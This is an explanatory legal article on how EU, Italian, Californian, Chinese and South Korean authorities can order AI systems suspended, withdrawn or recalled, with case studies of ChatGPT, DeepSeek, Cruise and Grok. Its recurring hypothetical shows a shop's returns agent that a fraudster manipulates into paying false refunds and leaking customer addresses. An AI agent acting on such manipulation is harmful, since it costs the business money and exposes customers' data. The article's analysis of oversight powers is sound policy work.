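# Government powers to order an AI system suspended, withdrawn or shut down

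## What a suspension, withdrawal or recall order is

A suspension, withdrawal or recall order is a public authority's order that a company stop supplying an AI system, stop using it, or disable copies that customers already have. In the European Union, the power to give such orders comes mainly from the AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence adopted in 2024. In the United States, such powers were mostly still proposals in late 2026.

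The European powers come from the law on ordinary goods such as toys and machinery, under which an inspector who finds a dangerous item can order it withdrawn from sale. AI systems fit that scheme awkwardly. Some can run code or send payments, and may do damage before an official has finished reviewing a complaint. One copy may also go wrong while thousands of identical copies work as they should. So it matters how quickly an order takes effect and how much it switches off.

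### Models, systems, agents and instances

For example, an online shoe shop might want software to handle returns. A large AI company has trained a model, the network that turns incoming text into a reply. A smaller software firm has built a returns assistant on that model by adding its own instructions and a connection to the order database, and sells it to the shoe shop and several hundred other shops. The assistant is an AI system. It is also an AI agent, because it uses tools to look up orders, print labels and pay refunds with little human direction.

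An agent instance is one running copy of an agent. When a customer called Anna writes in to return a pair of boots, the software starts an instance with her request as its task, a credential that lets it pay money from the shop's account, and a memory of the conversation. A second customer who writes in at the same minute gets a separate instance.

Now suppose that a fraudster contacts the shop, and the instance in that chat starts to pay refunds for boots nobody bought and to hand over other customers' home addresses. Someone could cut it off at any of four levels:

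- The shop stops that one instance or cancels its credential. Anna's return goes ahead.
- The shop turns the assistant off. All its returns wait.
- The software firm disables the assistant everywhere, and several hundred shops lose it.
- The AI company stops serving the model. The assistant goes down, and so does every other product that runs on the same model, including products that have nothing to do with shoes.

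European law has terms for only some of this. The AI Act's definitions are in Article 3, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* page reproduces as amended in July 2026. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, including "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments". The returns assistant clearly qualifies. A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can do a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can go into many different systems. Article 3 does not define an agent or an instance, so in law an agent is simply an AI system and there is no term for a single running copy.

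### Who can receive an order

Under Article 3, a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not anyone pays for it. The software firm is the provider of the returns assistant, and the AI company is the provider of the underlying model.

A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The shoe shop is therefore a deployer, but somebody who runs a similar agent at home to manage their own shopping is not.

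The Act uses "operator" as the collective term for providers, deployers, importers, distributors, manufacturers of products that contain AI, and the representatives that foreign providers appoint in the EU. Home users are not on that list, so under the Act an authority that wanted to stop an agent on a private laptop would have to turn to the provider or someone else in the supply chain.

The roles can be harder to assign than in the shoe shop example. If the shop had paid a contractor to build the assistant and then operated it under the shop's own brand, the shop could itself be the provider, since the definition includes those who "have" a system developed. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of these definitions, says that the degree of control that makes a customer a provider needs careful interpretation. An authority has to decide whether the customer is a provider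 before it can order the right party to act. That decision also affects what the order can achieve, because a deployer can normally stop a system only on its own premises or accounts, while a provider may be able to stop it for everyone.

### Withdrawal, recall and suspension

A withdrawal, in Article 3, is "any measure aiming to prevent an AI system in the supply chain" from reaching the market. If an authority ordered the withdrawal of the returns assistant, the software firm could not sign up new shops. The shops that already had the assistant could go on using it, and the instance that was talking to the fraudster would go on paying refunds. (Subscriptions blur the line somewhat. A firm that hosts its software supplies it afresh every day, and one could argue that a withdrawal ends that supply too. The separate definition of recall, which deals with systems already in deployers' hands,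 points the other way.)

Under the EU's AI Act, a recall is a measure that aims at "the return to the provider or taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have. This is broader than the definition in the EU's 2019 regulation on product checks, where a recall means the return of a product from its end user. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, as copied on Digital Policy Alert's *TITLE I* page, also covered only return to the provider. Lawmakers later added taking out of service and disabling, so a software firm that remotely revokes its customers' access keys has carried out a recall.

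Article 3 does not define suspension, so the word has its ordinary meaning of a temporary stop to the use or supply of a system. For example, the shoe shop might switch the assistant off on Monday, wait for a repair and switch it on again on Thursday. An authority can get the same result without calling the order a suspension, by prohibiting or restricting supply for a limited period.

### Product-safety law and the AI Act

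Under EU product law, a maker must show that a product meets common European requirements before it goes on sale. National market surveillance authorities then check products on the market and order corrections where they find faults.

The AI Act follows this pattern. The legal scholar Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, calls it "product safety legislation at heart", because it treats AI systems as products that harmonised rules should make safe. General-purpose AI models are an exception, as the Commission supervises them directly through its AI Office.

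Article 74 of the AI Act (Future of Life Institute, *Article 74*) extends the 2019 regulation to AI systems. References to a product in that regulation also cover AI systems, and references to an "economic operator" cover every operator under the Act. A business like the shoe shop can therefore receive orders as the deployer of a faulty AI system, whereas as the buyer of a faulty label printer it would be a professional end user, whom the authority protects.

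In *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market*, Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025) describe the AI Act as the special law and the 2019 regulation as the general law, which applies wherever the Act has no rule of its own. They also note that enforcement through market surveillance authorities is unique to the EU.

Article 74 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force six days earlier, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, postpones the duties on high-risk AI systems, such as tools for hiring staff or detecting exam fraud. Authorities therefore received their enforcement powers before some of the most important requirements they are meant to enforce took effect.

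### How Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 works

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* requires every member state to appoint market surveillance authorities and give them certain minimum powers. They can demand technical documents, enter business premises, inspect without notice, and buy samples under a cover identity in order to take them apart. Article 74 of the AI Act allows them to inspect and sample AI systems remotely. National law determines whether an authority uses a given power by itself, through another public body, or only after applying to a court, which can greatly affect how quickly it acts.

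Much depends on whether something is a "product presenting a risk". This is a product that could harm health, safety, consumers, the environment, public security or another interest that EU product law protects, to a degree beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose or foreseeable use. Risk means the probability that a hazard causes harm, combined with the severity of that harm. A kitchen knife can injure its owner without meeting this definition, because a knife has to cut, but a toy car whose wheels come off in a toddler's mouth does meet it.

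The AI Act adopts this definition, but only for risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79* page shows. In the shoe shop, an authority could act more easily on the leaked home addresses, because the protection of personal data is a fundamental right. The false refunds are a harder case because they cost the shop money, and an authority would have to explain which person's right the loss affects.

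When an authority finds that a product endangers users or breaks the rules, it must without delay require the company to take corrective action within a period it sets. Under the regulation, the company may have to repair the product, stop selling it, withdraw or recall it, destroy it, or make it inoperable. The authority can use milder measures, such as warnings or conditions on sale, only if the danger arises in certain conditions or for certain users. If the company fails to act or the danger persists, the authority must ensure that the product leaves the market or that its sale stops, and must inform the public, the Commission and the other member states.

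Under European product law, an authority must give the exact grounds for an order and explain how to challenge it. Before issuing the order, it must give the company a chance to be heard, with at least 10 working days to respond. If the case is too urgent for that, on grounds of health, safety or another public interest that the product rules protect, the authority can issue an order that takes effect immediately. It must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the order promptly. The authority has to justify the urgency in each case.

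A "serious risk" is one that the authority judges to need rapid intervention, even if the harm would come later. The authority must then get the product withdrawn or recalled if no other effective means would remove the risk, or else prohibit its supply. If the matter reaches beyond its own country, it must also notify the Commission immediately through the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products. The regulation uses the word "immediately" only for this notification and sets no deadline in hours or days for the decision itself. The authority needs a proper risk assessment before it can call a risk serious, and it must still hold the hearing unless the case is also too urgent for one.

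Enforcement takes longer across borders. Suppose the shoe shop is in Belgium and the software firm is in Ireland. If the Belgian authority cannot get the technical information it needs, it can ask its Irish counterpart, which has up to 30 days to supply it. Once one country's authority has found a product non-compliant, the others presume it is too unless their own investigation concludes otherwise.

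The European Commission's 2026 work programme includes a review of the 2019 regulation as part of a planned "European product act" (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The European Economic and Social Committee's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 on market surveillance and compliance of products* recommends that future revisions address the specific characteristics of AI. The committee represents employers, trade unions and other civil-society groups, and its role is advisory.

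### The four steps of an order

Any order, whether for a toy or an AI agent, takes four steps: someone detects the problem, someone tells the authority, the authority decides, and someone carries out the order. The total time is the sum of all four, and a law that speeds up one step may leave the others as slow as before.

Toys and agents differ most in how easily people can detect a problem. An inspector can buy a toy in a shop and pull at its wheels, and a parent can see that a wheel has come off. The refunds in the shoe shop leave traces only in the shop's bank account and in the logs of the shop and the software firm. People outside those companies can't see anything wrong unless a customer notices that a stranger has their address.

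For toys, machinery and certain other goods, the 2019 regulation requires a responsible business in the EU to inform the authorities when it has reason to believe that a product presents a risk. AI systems are not on the list of goods this duty covers, but the AI Act has its own reporting duties. Anyone can also complain to the authorities, which must have a procedure for following up complaints.

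The decision stage runs from opening the file to issuing the order. It includes collecting documents, assessing the risk, hearing the company and, in some countries, going to court. The AI Act's procedure for AI systems adds deadlines to this stage. An agent instance may have finished its task within minutes, before an official has opened the file.

A company can also act without an order from an authority. If the shoe shop notices the false refunds itself, it can stop the instance immediately. The 2019 regulation uses the term "voluntary measure" for corrective action that no authority has required. This will often be the fastest way to stop a single misbehaving agent, but it works only if the company notices the problem and is willing to act.

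Even when a company does not act voluntarily, it usually has to carry out the order itself, because the authority cannot turn the system off directly. The authority can write to the shop, the software firm or both, and one of them has to find the right instance, credential or product and turn it off. Authorities must have a procedure for verifying that companies took the required action. An official can check the shelves for a toy, but the evidence for an agent will usually be logs that the company itself keeps.

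## Suspensions ordered under older laws, from ChatGPT in Italy to Cruise robotaxis

Regulators stopped AI services under older laws before the AI Act created specific powers to do so. Italy's data protection authority used privacy law against two chatbots, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's robotaxi permits. The dates in each case show how long the four steps took.

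### ChatGPT in Italy, March 2023

The legal basis in Italy was Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The article gives every national data protection authority corrective powers, from warnings up to "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban" on processing personal data. Processing means almost anything done with the data, including collecting and storing it. A chatbot processes whatever its users type, so a company banned from processing the data of people in Italy can hardly offer them a chatbot. The Italian authority, known as the Garante, had already used this power in February 2023 against Replika, a companion chatbot.

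On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI, the American company that runs ChatGPT, fixed the bug (PPC Land, 2026). OpenAI said the Garante stepped in after reading about the leak in the press, according to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), which later reviewed the case. The Garante went on to accuse OpenAI of failing to notify it of the leak.

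On 30 March, ten days after the leak, the president of the Garante signed an urgent order alone, under an internal rule for urgent cases. The full panel ratified it on 8 April. The lawyers Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, list the four findings behind it:

- OpenAI gave no privacy notice to the people whose data it collected.
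- It had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data.
- ChatGPT's answers did not always match the facts, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate personal data.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms excluded children under 13.

None of the four concerned the leak that had drawn the Garante's attention.

The order took effect when OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to report what it had done in response. ChatGPT kept working in Italy for most of 31 March, the day the Garante announced the order. That evening OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company was withdrawing ChatGPT there, according to casilli.fr's *ChatGPT banned over data privacy* (2023). He wrote that OpenAI would "of course defer" to the Italian government, The Decoder (2023) reported.

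The Garante had only limited the processing of data, not ordered a shutdown, and OpenAI itself blocked access, as a 2023 press article in Bollettino ADAPT points out. But OpenAI had no obvious way to comply overnight and keep the service open.

The block did not cover everything that ran on OpenAI's models. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *ChatGPT disabled for users in Italy*, one user wrote that OpenAI's API, which other firms use to build its models into their products, still worked. So did Microsoft's search engine Bing, whose chat function used an OpenAI model. This is a single user's post, but it fits an order about ChatGPT, since OpenAI had turned off one system in one country and left the model running. Blocking Italian users also did little to address the complaint about training data, which OpenAI had already collected.

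OpenAI wrote to the Garante on 3 April and met its panel by video on 5 April, six days after the order. On 6 and 7 April it asked the authority to lift the restriction. The Garante answered on 11 April with nine conditions, which Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) sets out. Seven were due by 30 April. OpenAI had to publish a privacy notice and show it to Italian users before they registered or logged back in. It had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and start asking users their age to turn away minors. It also had to let people object to the use of their data and get false statements about them corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible. Some of these rights extended to people who had never used ChatGPT.

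The other two conditions, which had later deadlines, required OpenAI to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and to submit a plan for proper age verification by 31 May.

The Garante agreed to suspend its urgent order once OpenAI had met the first seven conditions, and kept the right to issue another if the changes fell short. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, two days before the deadline (Fortune, 2023), after four weeks offline in Italy. Some of the changes also applied outside Italy, including a form that let all European users keep their chats out of the training data (Privacy Laws & Business, *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*). Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a commentary otherwise sceptical of European enforcement, credits the temporary ban with these changes.

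### The ChatGPT fine and the court

The investigation went on for another 18 months. On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to pay for a six-month information campaign. One charge was that OpenAI had not run a campaign the Garante demanded in April 2023.

The Tribunale di Roma annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026, holding that the Garante was no longer the competent authority. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company established in the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where it is established, at least for processing that affects several countries. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act against it. The company then set up an Irish subsidiary, which the Irish Data Protection Commission formally recognised on 15 February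 2024. The Garante had not yet taken its final decision, so in the court's view it should have sent the case to Ireland.

The Garante had sent Ireland the breaches it considered ongoing and kept those it considered finished. The court rejected this split, partly because a judge would have to examine the merits of a case just to determine who could bring it.

Commentators disagree about what happens now to the breaches that ended before OpenAI had any establishment in Ireland. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, predicts that the Irish authority will take them up. The critique *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) argues that Ireland probably cannot punish them, in which case nobody can. The court relied on an opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, that pending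 cases move to the new lead authority. This supports the law firm's reading, but the opinion is not binding legislation, and the critique suggests that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the point.

The ruling matters less for emergency stops than for fines. The court mentioned Article 66 of the GDPR, which lets any authority concerned take provisional measures when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. These measures apply only in the authority's own country and last at most three months, which would have been long enough in 2023. So the Garante could probably still block a chatbot whose maker has its European base in Dublin, but it would have to justify the urgency and would normally need the Irish authority for anything permanent.

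### DeepSeek, January 2025

The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. On 28 January it asked the two firms behind the service what personal data they collected, why, and whether they stored it in China. The firms replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

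The order was again based on Article 58 and again took effect on receipt. This time the Garante called the limitation "definitive", although it had only just opened its investigation. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) gives the reasons. The privacy policy existed only in English and did not explain the legal basis for each use of data. The firms stored the data in China, had appointed no representative in the EU, and had not properly answered the Garante's questions.

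The Garante also checked what still worked on the day of the order. The app was no longer in the Apple and Google stores, but the website was open and registered users could log in. The app's removal, the only clear interruption to the service, came before the order. ThePrint had reported it the previous day and noted that the app still worked for Italians who had it on their phones.

At least at first, DeepSeek obeyed the order only in part, Longo reported in the Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. People could still use the website and any copy of the app they had already downloaded. The Garante then tried, without much hope, to get internet providers to block the service, as they do with pirate sites. A company that ignores such an order faces a criminal penalty under Italian law and a fine under the GDPR, but neither is easy to enforce against firms in Hangzhou and Beijing.

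In March 2026 Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban as still in force and DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market. That is plausible for the app stores, but the commentary does not cover the website, where the Garante had found the gap. DeepSeek also publishes models that anyone can download and run, and because the order binds only the two Chinese firms, it does not apply to people in Italy who run their own copies.

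According to *Establish, Then Escape?*, about a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek in parallel, which they can do because it has no establishment in the EU. Under the reasoning of the Rome judgment, if DeepSeek opened one and obtained recognition for it, all those cases would have to move to a single country.

### Cruise robotaxis, October 2023

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. It needed permits from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which can suspend them at once if it finds an unreasonable risk to public safety.

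On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

The crash became public immediately, but the dragging did not. According to the DMV's suspension order, the video Cruise first showed officials ended before the car moved again. The department learned of that second movement from another agency and received the full recording on 13 October. Cruise disputed this account and said it had shared the material proactively.

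The California DMV suspended the permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash and 11 days after it received the full video. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites four provisions of the state's rules on autonomous vehicles. Under the first two, the department found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The third covers testing that puts the public at unreasonable risk, and the fourth says the DMV must suspend a testing permit immediately when safety on the road requires it.

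The order suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, who could take over from behind the wheel. Although only one car had caused the injury, the whole California fleet had to stop operating without a safety driver. There was a reason for such a broad order, since the cars ran the same software and any of them might have reacted to such a crash in the same way.

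Cruise had five days to appeal. Instead it halted its robotaxi service across the United States, including in states where the DMV had no authority. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars. A recall under American vehicle law, unlike one under the AI Act, requires the manufacturer to fix a safety defect, and Cruise could do so with an update that kept the cars stationary after a crash of this kind.

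The suspension had no end date. The DMV gave Cruise a list of steps for getting its permits back and said it would not reinstate them until Cruise had completed those steps to the department's satisfaction. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless service in California.

The California Public Utilities Commission had powers over robotaxis that overlapped with the DMV's, and San Francisco had asked it to set safety requirements before allowing robotaxis to expand (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). But Cruise needed a DMV permit to run cars without a human driver, so the DMV could stop the driverless fleet without waiting for the commission.

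### China, South Korea and the blocks on Grok

China and South Korea have written powers to stop AI systems into rules made specifically for AI. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. Where no other law sets a penalty, Article 21 lets the authorities warn a provider or give it a deadline to correct a breach. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. Article 20 lets the internet regulator have services from abroad blocked by technical means.

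Article 14 of the Chinese rules also provides a narrower tool. A provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activity must act against that user, for example by restricting or ending their access, and must report the matter. This is much closer to stopping a single instance than anything the Garante or the DMV ordered, but it relies on the provider to notice the problem.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 40 lets the Minister of Science and ICT investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it. The fine for ignoring such an order is at most 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

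Also in January 2026, Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Both governments restricted access within their own countries instead of waiting for xAI to switch the service off. They lifted the blocks within weeks, after xAI promised safeguards.

In Italy's most recent chatbot case, in July 2026, the Garante imposed a €158,000 fine on the American company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with virtual characters. The faults included weak protection of minors and poor age checks, which had also been a ground for the ChatGPT order. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported the fine but no order to stop the service.

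### What made the fast orders fast

The authorities knew which company to contact because OpenAI, DeepSeek and Cruise each ran their service under their own name and on their own servers or cars. The shoe shop's returns assistant, by contrast, involves three companies. OpenAI could block a whole country from its servers, and Cruise could keep its whole fleet off the road.

DeepSeek was just as easy to identify and could presumably have closed its website to Italians, but it denied that the law applied to it. An authority also needs leverage over the company. The DMV controlled Cruise's permits, and OpenAI probably had too much to lose in Europe to ignore the Garante.

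Neither the Garante nor the DMV had to hold a full hearing or go to court before it acted. A single official signed the ChatGPT order, and the talks with the company came afterwards. Ireland's data protection authority took a slower route in August 2024, when it applied urgently to the High Court to stop the social network X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts. The case ended in September, when X agreed to stop permanently.

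Much of the remaining difference in speed comes from how easily the regulator could get evidence. The Garante could find many of the faults at ChatGPT and DeepSeek from the outside, by looking for a privacy notice or an age check. The DMV needed a video that Cruise held, and half of the 22 days passed before it had the complete recording. The shoe shop's false refunds would be more like the Cruise case, because a regulator would need evidence it couldn't see from the outside.

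The breadth of the orders also saved time. The Garante stopped ChatGPT throughout Italy without deciding which conversations were unlawful, and the DMV stopped all of Cruise's driverless cars in California without finding out which ones would drag a pedestrian.

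## The orders that EU authorities can give under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, an authority generally examines the AI system, then orders the company to fix any problems, and imposes a ban itself only if the company fails to act. The Garante and the California DMV, by contrast, could stop a service first and argue about the details later.

Article 79 sets out this procedure, and Articles 80 to 83 adapt it to special cases. National market surveillance authorities apply it to most AI systems. The European Commission's AI Office supervises some systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and Article 93 gives the Commission a separate power over models. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows all these provisions with the July 2026 changes.

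### The steps of Article 79

The procedure starts when a national authority has "sufficient reason" to think that an AI system presents a risk. The risk must be to health, safety or fundamental rights, and greater than is acceptable for the system's use. The authority does not need proof at this point, so a customer's complaint or a newspaper report could be enough.

The authority then has to evaluate whether the system complies with all the requirements of the AI Act, paying particular attention to risks for vulnerable groups. If a fundamental right is at stake, the authority must also inform and cooperate with the national body that protects that right, for example an equality body or a data protection authority. The companies involved have to cooperate too. The Act sets no deadline for the evaluation.

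If the authority finds a breach, it must "without undue delay" order the relevant company to bring the system into compliance, withdraw it or recall it. The finding can come "in the course of that evaluation", so one clear breach is enough for an order even if the evaluation is unfinished.

The authority also sets the deadline for carrying out the order, which can be at most 15 working days, or less where EU law on the product in question sets a shorter limit. Article 79 sets no minimum, so it allows a deadline of one day.

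If the company has not taken adequate action by then, the authority must take provisional measures itself. It can prohibit or restrict the supply of the system in its own country, withdraw it or recall it. The measures are provisional because other member states and the Commission can object to them, but they take effect in the meantime.

### An order needs a breach

A risk is enough for an authority to start evaluating an AI system under Article 79, but the authority can give an order under that article only if it also finds a breach of the Act. Few of the Act's requirements apply to an ordinary AI agent.

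Suppose that an authority examines the shoe shop's returns assistant, which has handed out customers' home addresses. The assistant is not a high-risk system, because handling returns is not among the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, marking exams and scoring people's credit. The assistant's maker must still make sure that customers know they are dealing with a machine, and nobody may use the assistant for a practice that the Act bans. If both requirements are met, the authority has probably found no breach of the Act, even though the assistant is dangerous.

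Article 82 covers only high-risk systems that comply with the rules but are still dangerous. For other systems, an authority would have to rely on the 2019 regulation on product checks, which lets it act against a product that endangers users' health or safety, or that presents a serious risk, even if the product breaks no rules. A firm might reply that the AI Act is the special law here, as Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou describe it, and that Article 82 deliberately leaves other systems out. The Act does not settle whether authorities can use the 2019 regulation in this way.

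The data protection authority may be the better one to ask about the leaked addresses. It could limit the processing of personal data under the GDPR, as the Garante did with ChatGPT, without having to find a breach of the AI Act.

### What the right to be heard costs in time

Article 79 expressly keeps the rule that a company gets at least 10 working days to respond before an order. The company may then get 15 working days to comply. Together these periods come to 25 working days, or five weeks, on top of the time the evaluation takes, whereas the fraudster in the shoe shop's chat needs only a few minutes.

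In an urgent case, the authority can postpone the hearing until after the order. It can also set a deadline of a few hours, since 15 working days is the maximum. Most of the delay then comes from the evaluation, because the authority still has to find a breach first.

An authority in a hurry would probably look for the breach that is easiest to prove. Something similar happened with ChatGPT, when a data leak drew the Garante's attention and a missing privacy notice became one of the grounds for the order. Under the AI Act, the obvious equivalent would be a chatbot that does not disclose that it is a machine, which an official can check in one conversation. But the company could then comply by adding the disclosure, and the authority would have no ground under Article 79 for keeping the system switched off, whatever its original concern.

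### How an order spreads to other countries

An order from one country can have effects across the EU long before other authorities have agreed with it. Under Article 79, a company that receives an order must take corrective action for all the systems concerned that it has made available in the EU. So if the Irish authority orders the software firm to repair the returns assistant, the firm must also repair it for its Belgian and Spanish customers.

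If a breach extends beyond an authority's own country, the authority must tell the Commission and the other member states what it found and what it ordered. It must notify them again if it takes provisional measures. The second notice identifies the system and its supply chain, describes the breach, the risk and the measures, and includes the company's arguments.

The notice must also state whether the cause is one or more of the following:

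- a practice that the Act bans
- a high-risk system's failure to meet the requirements for such systems
- a shortcoming in the technical standards that the system followed
- a breach of the transparency rules in Article 50, such as the duty to disclose that a chatbot is a machine

The other countries and the Commission then have three months to object. If none does, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must take appropriate restrictive measures in their own markets. If one does, Article 81 requires the Commission to consult the country and the company and to decide within six months of the notice. If the Commission sides with the authority, all member states must restrict the system. Otherwise the authority must lift its measure.

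Both periods are shorter for banned practices, as the following table shows.

| Stage | Ordinary breach | Banned practice |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of the system | No deadline | No deadline |
| Company's time to respond before the order | At least 10 working days; none before the order if urgent | Same |
| Company's time to carry out the order | At most 15 working days, or a shorter limit in product law | Same |
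| Objections by other states or the Commission | 3 months from the notice | 30 days from the notice |
| Commission's decision if there is an objection | Within 6 months of the notice | Within 60 days of the notice |

The faster track only shortens the time before the rest of the EU has to follow the first order, and doesn't speed up that order itself. The shorter wait matters most when a company has ignored one country's authority and goes on selling elsewhere.

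### Who can receive an order

Orders under Articles 79 and 82 go to the "relevant operator", which can be a provider, like the software firm, or a deployer, like the shoe shop.

Withdrawal makes little sense for a shop, because the shop does not supply the assistant to anyone. But a recall includes disabling a system that a deployer already has, and an order to correct a system could require the shop to change the assistant's settings or reduce its access to money. An order to the shop alone would not affect the several hundred other shops. Such an order is probably the narrowest that Article 79 clearly allows, since the Act has no term for a single running copy of a system.

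Articles 80 and 83 allow authorities to give orders only to the provider, and Article 93 covers only providers of general-purpose models. An authority relying on these articles to stop one customer's use of a system or model would have to go through the company that made it.

Some agents may have no operator whom the authority can reach. The Act exempts free and open-source systems, except those that are high-risk, involve a banned practice or fall under the transparency rules. An open-source agent that talks to people would normally fall under the transparency rules, but one that works in the background might not.

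### Whether harm to property is enough

The Act's definition of a serious incident includes "serious harm to property or the environment", but Article 79 does not mention property. A provider might therefore have to report a loss that would not, by itself, count as a risk under Article 79.

An authority could argue that property is also a fundamental right, because Article 17 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects it. The Future of Life Institute's notes on Article 79 support this reading, since they refer to the whole Charter when explaining fundamental rights. An agent that emptied people's bank accounts could then present a risk under Article 79, particularly if its victims could no longer pay for food or rent.

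The argument is weaker for a shop that loses money on false refunds. If every financial loss affected a fundamental right, there would have been little reason to restrict Article 79 to health, safety and fundamental rights. Ordinary commercial losses are probably not enough, though the courts may interpret the text differently.

Neither of the two ways around the problem helps much with the returns assistant. Article 82 also covers "other aspects of public interest protection", which might include property, but it applies only to high-risk systems. The 2019 regulation lets an authority order corrections whenever a product breaks the rules, whatever harm it causes, but the authority again has to find a breach.

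### Misclassified, compliant and badly documented systems

**Article 80** deals with providers who wrongly treat their systems as exempt. A provider can conclude that a system meant for one of the listed uses is not high-risk, for example because it does only a narrow preparatory task. A firm might say this of a recruitment tool that puts CVs into a standard format. If an authority has sufficient reason to disagree, it must evaluate the classification. If it finds that the tool is high-risk, it must order the provider to meet the requirements for such systems.

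The authority chooses the deadline, and Article 80 does not repeat the maximum of 15 working days. A provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified its system to avoid the rules. If the provider's corrective action is inadequate, the authority takes the provisional measures in Article 79. Authorities can find cases in an EU database where providers must register the systems they have exempted in this way.

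**Article 82** covers a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people. An example might be a tool for ranking emergency calls that passed every required test but puts callers with a particular accent at the back of the queue. The authority must first evaluate the system under Article 79 and consult the national body that protects fundamental rights. It then requires the company to remove the risk. Member states must inform the Commission immediately, and the Commission decides whether the measure is justified, although the Act sets no deadline for that decision.

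**Article 83** covers paperwork faults, such as when a system lacks the CE marking that shows conformity with EU rules, or when the provider has not registered the system, drawn up the declaration of conformity or kept the technical documents. The authority sets a deadline for correcting the fault. If the fault persists, the authority must restrict or prohibit a high-risk system, or ensure that it is taken off the market.

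A case over missing paperwork may be the quickest to prove, because the official only has to look for a document. But the remedy is weak, as it is for a missing chatbot notice, because the company can end the case by producing the document.

Article 76 of the Act also allows authorities to suspend AI systems, but only during tests. If a company is testing a system in real conditions, outside the laboratory, the authority can suspend or end the test in its country after a serious incident or if the company breaks the conditions for such tests. It must give its reasons and explain how the company can challenge the decision. The authority does not have to order corrections first and wait for the company to fail to make them, so this power is closer to an emergency stop than anything in Article 79.

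### Which authority gives the order

Sector regulators often take the place of a general AI authority. For products such as lifts, toys and medical devices, the authority that already checks the product normally also checks the AI in it. It follows the procedure in the product's own law if the procedure gives equivalent protection. Financial supervisors are responsible for high-risk systems that banks use in connection with their financial services.

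The amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the AI Office sole responsibility for two further groups of systems. The first is systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, as ChatGPT does. The second is systems that are part of the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU regulates under its Digital Services Act.

National authorities remain responsible for several exceptions to the same-company group, including AI in products covered by their own EU safety laws, safety components of critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply, and systems for the administration of justice.

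National authorities also supervise the returns assistant, because different companies made the model and the assistant. If the AI company sold its own returns assistant, the AI Office would supervise the AI company, while the national authority would remain responsible for the shoe shop as the deployer. A Belgian authority could still order the shop to switch the assistant off. To get an order covering every shop, it would have to send the AI Office a request with its reasons and evidence, and the AI Office would have up to four months to say whether it intended to act. By comparison, the Garante stopped DeepSeek two days after its first letter.

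The AI Office has the powers of a national authority over the systems it supervises. It can also order a company to explain its system and to keep data that may serve as evidence. Before it formally finds a breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings, including the measures it is considering. If it then finds a breach, its decision gives the company a "reasonable period" to comply. The company can offer commitments. If the AI Office makes these binding, it can close the case without finding a breach.

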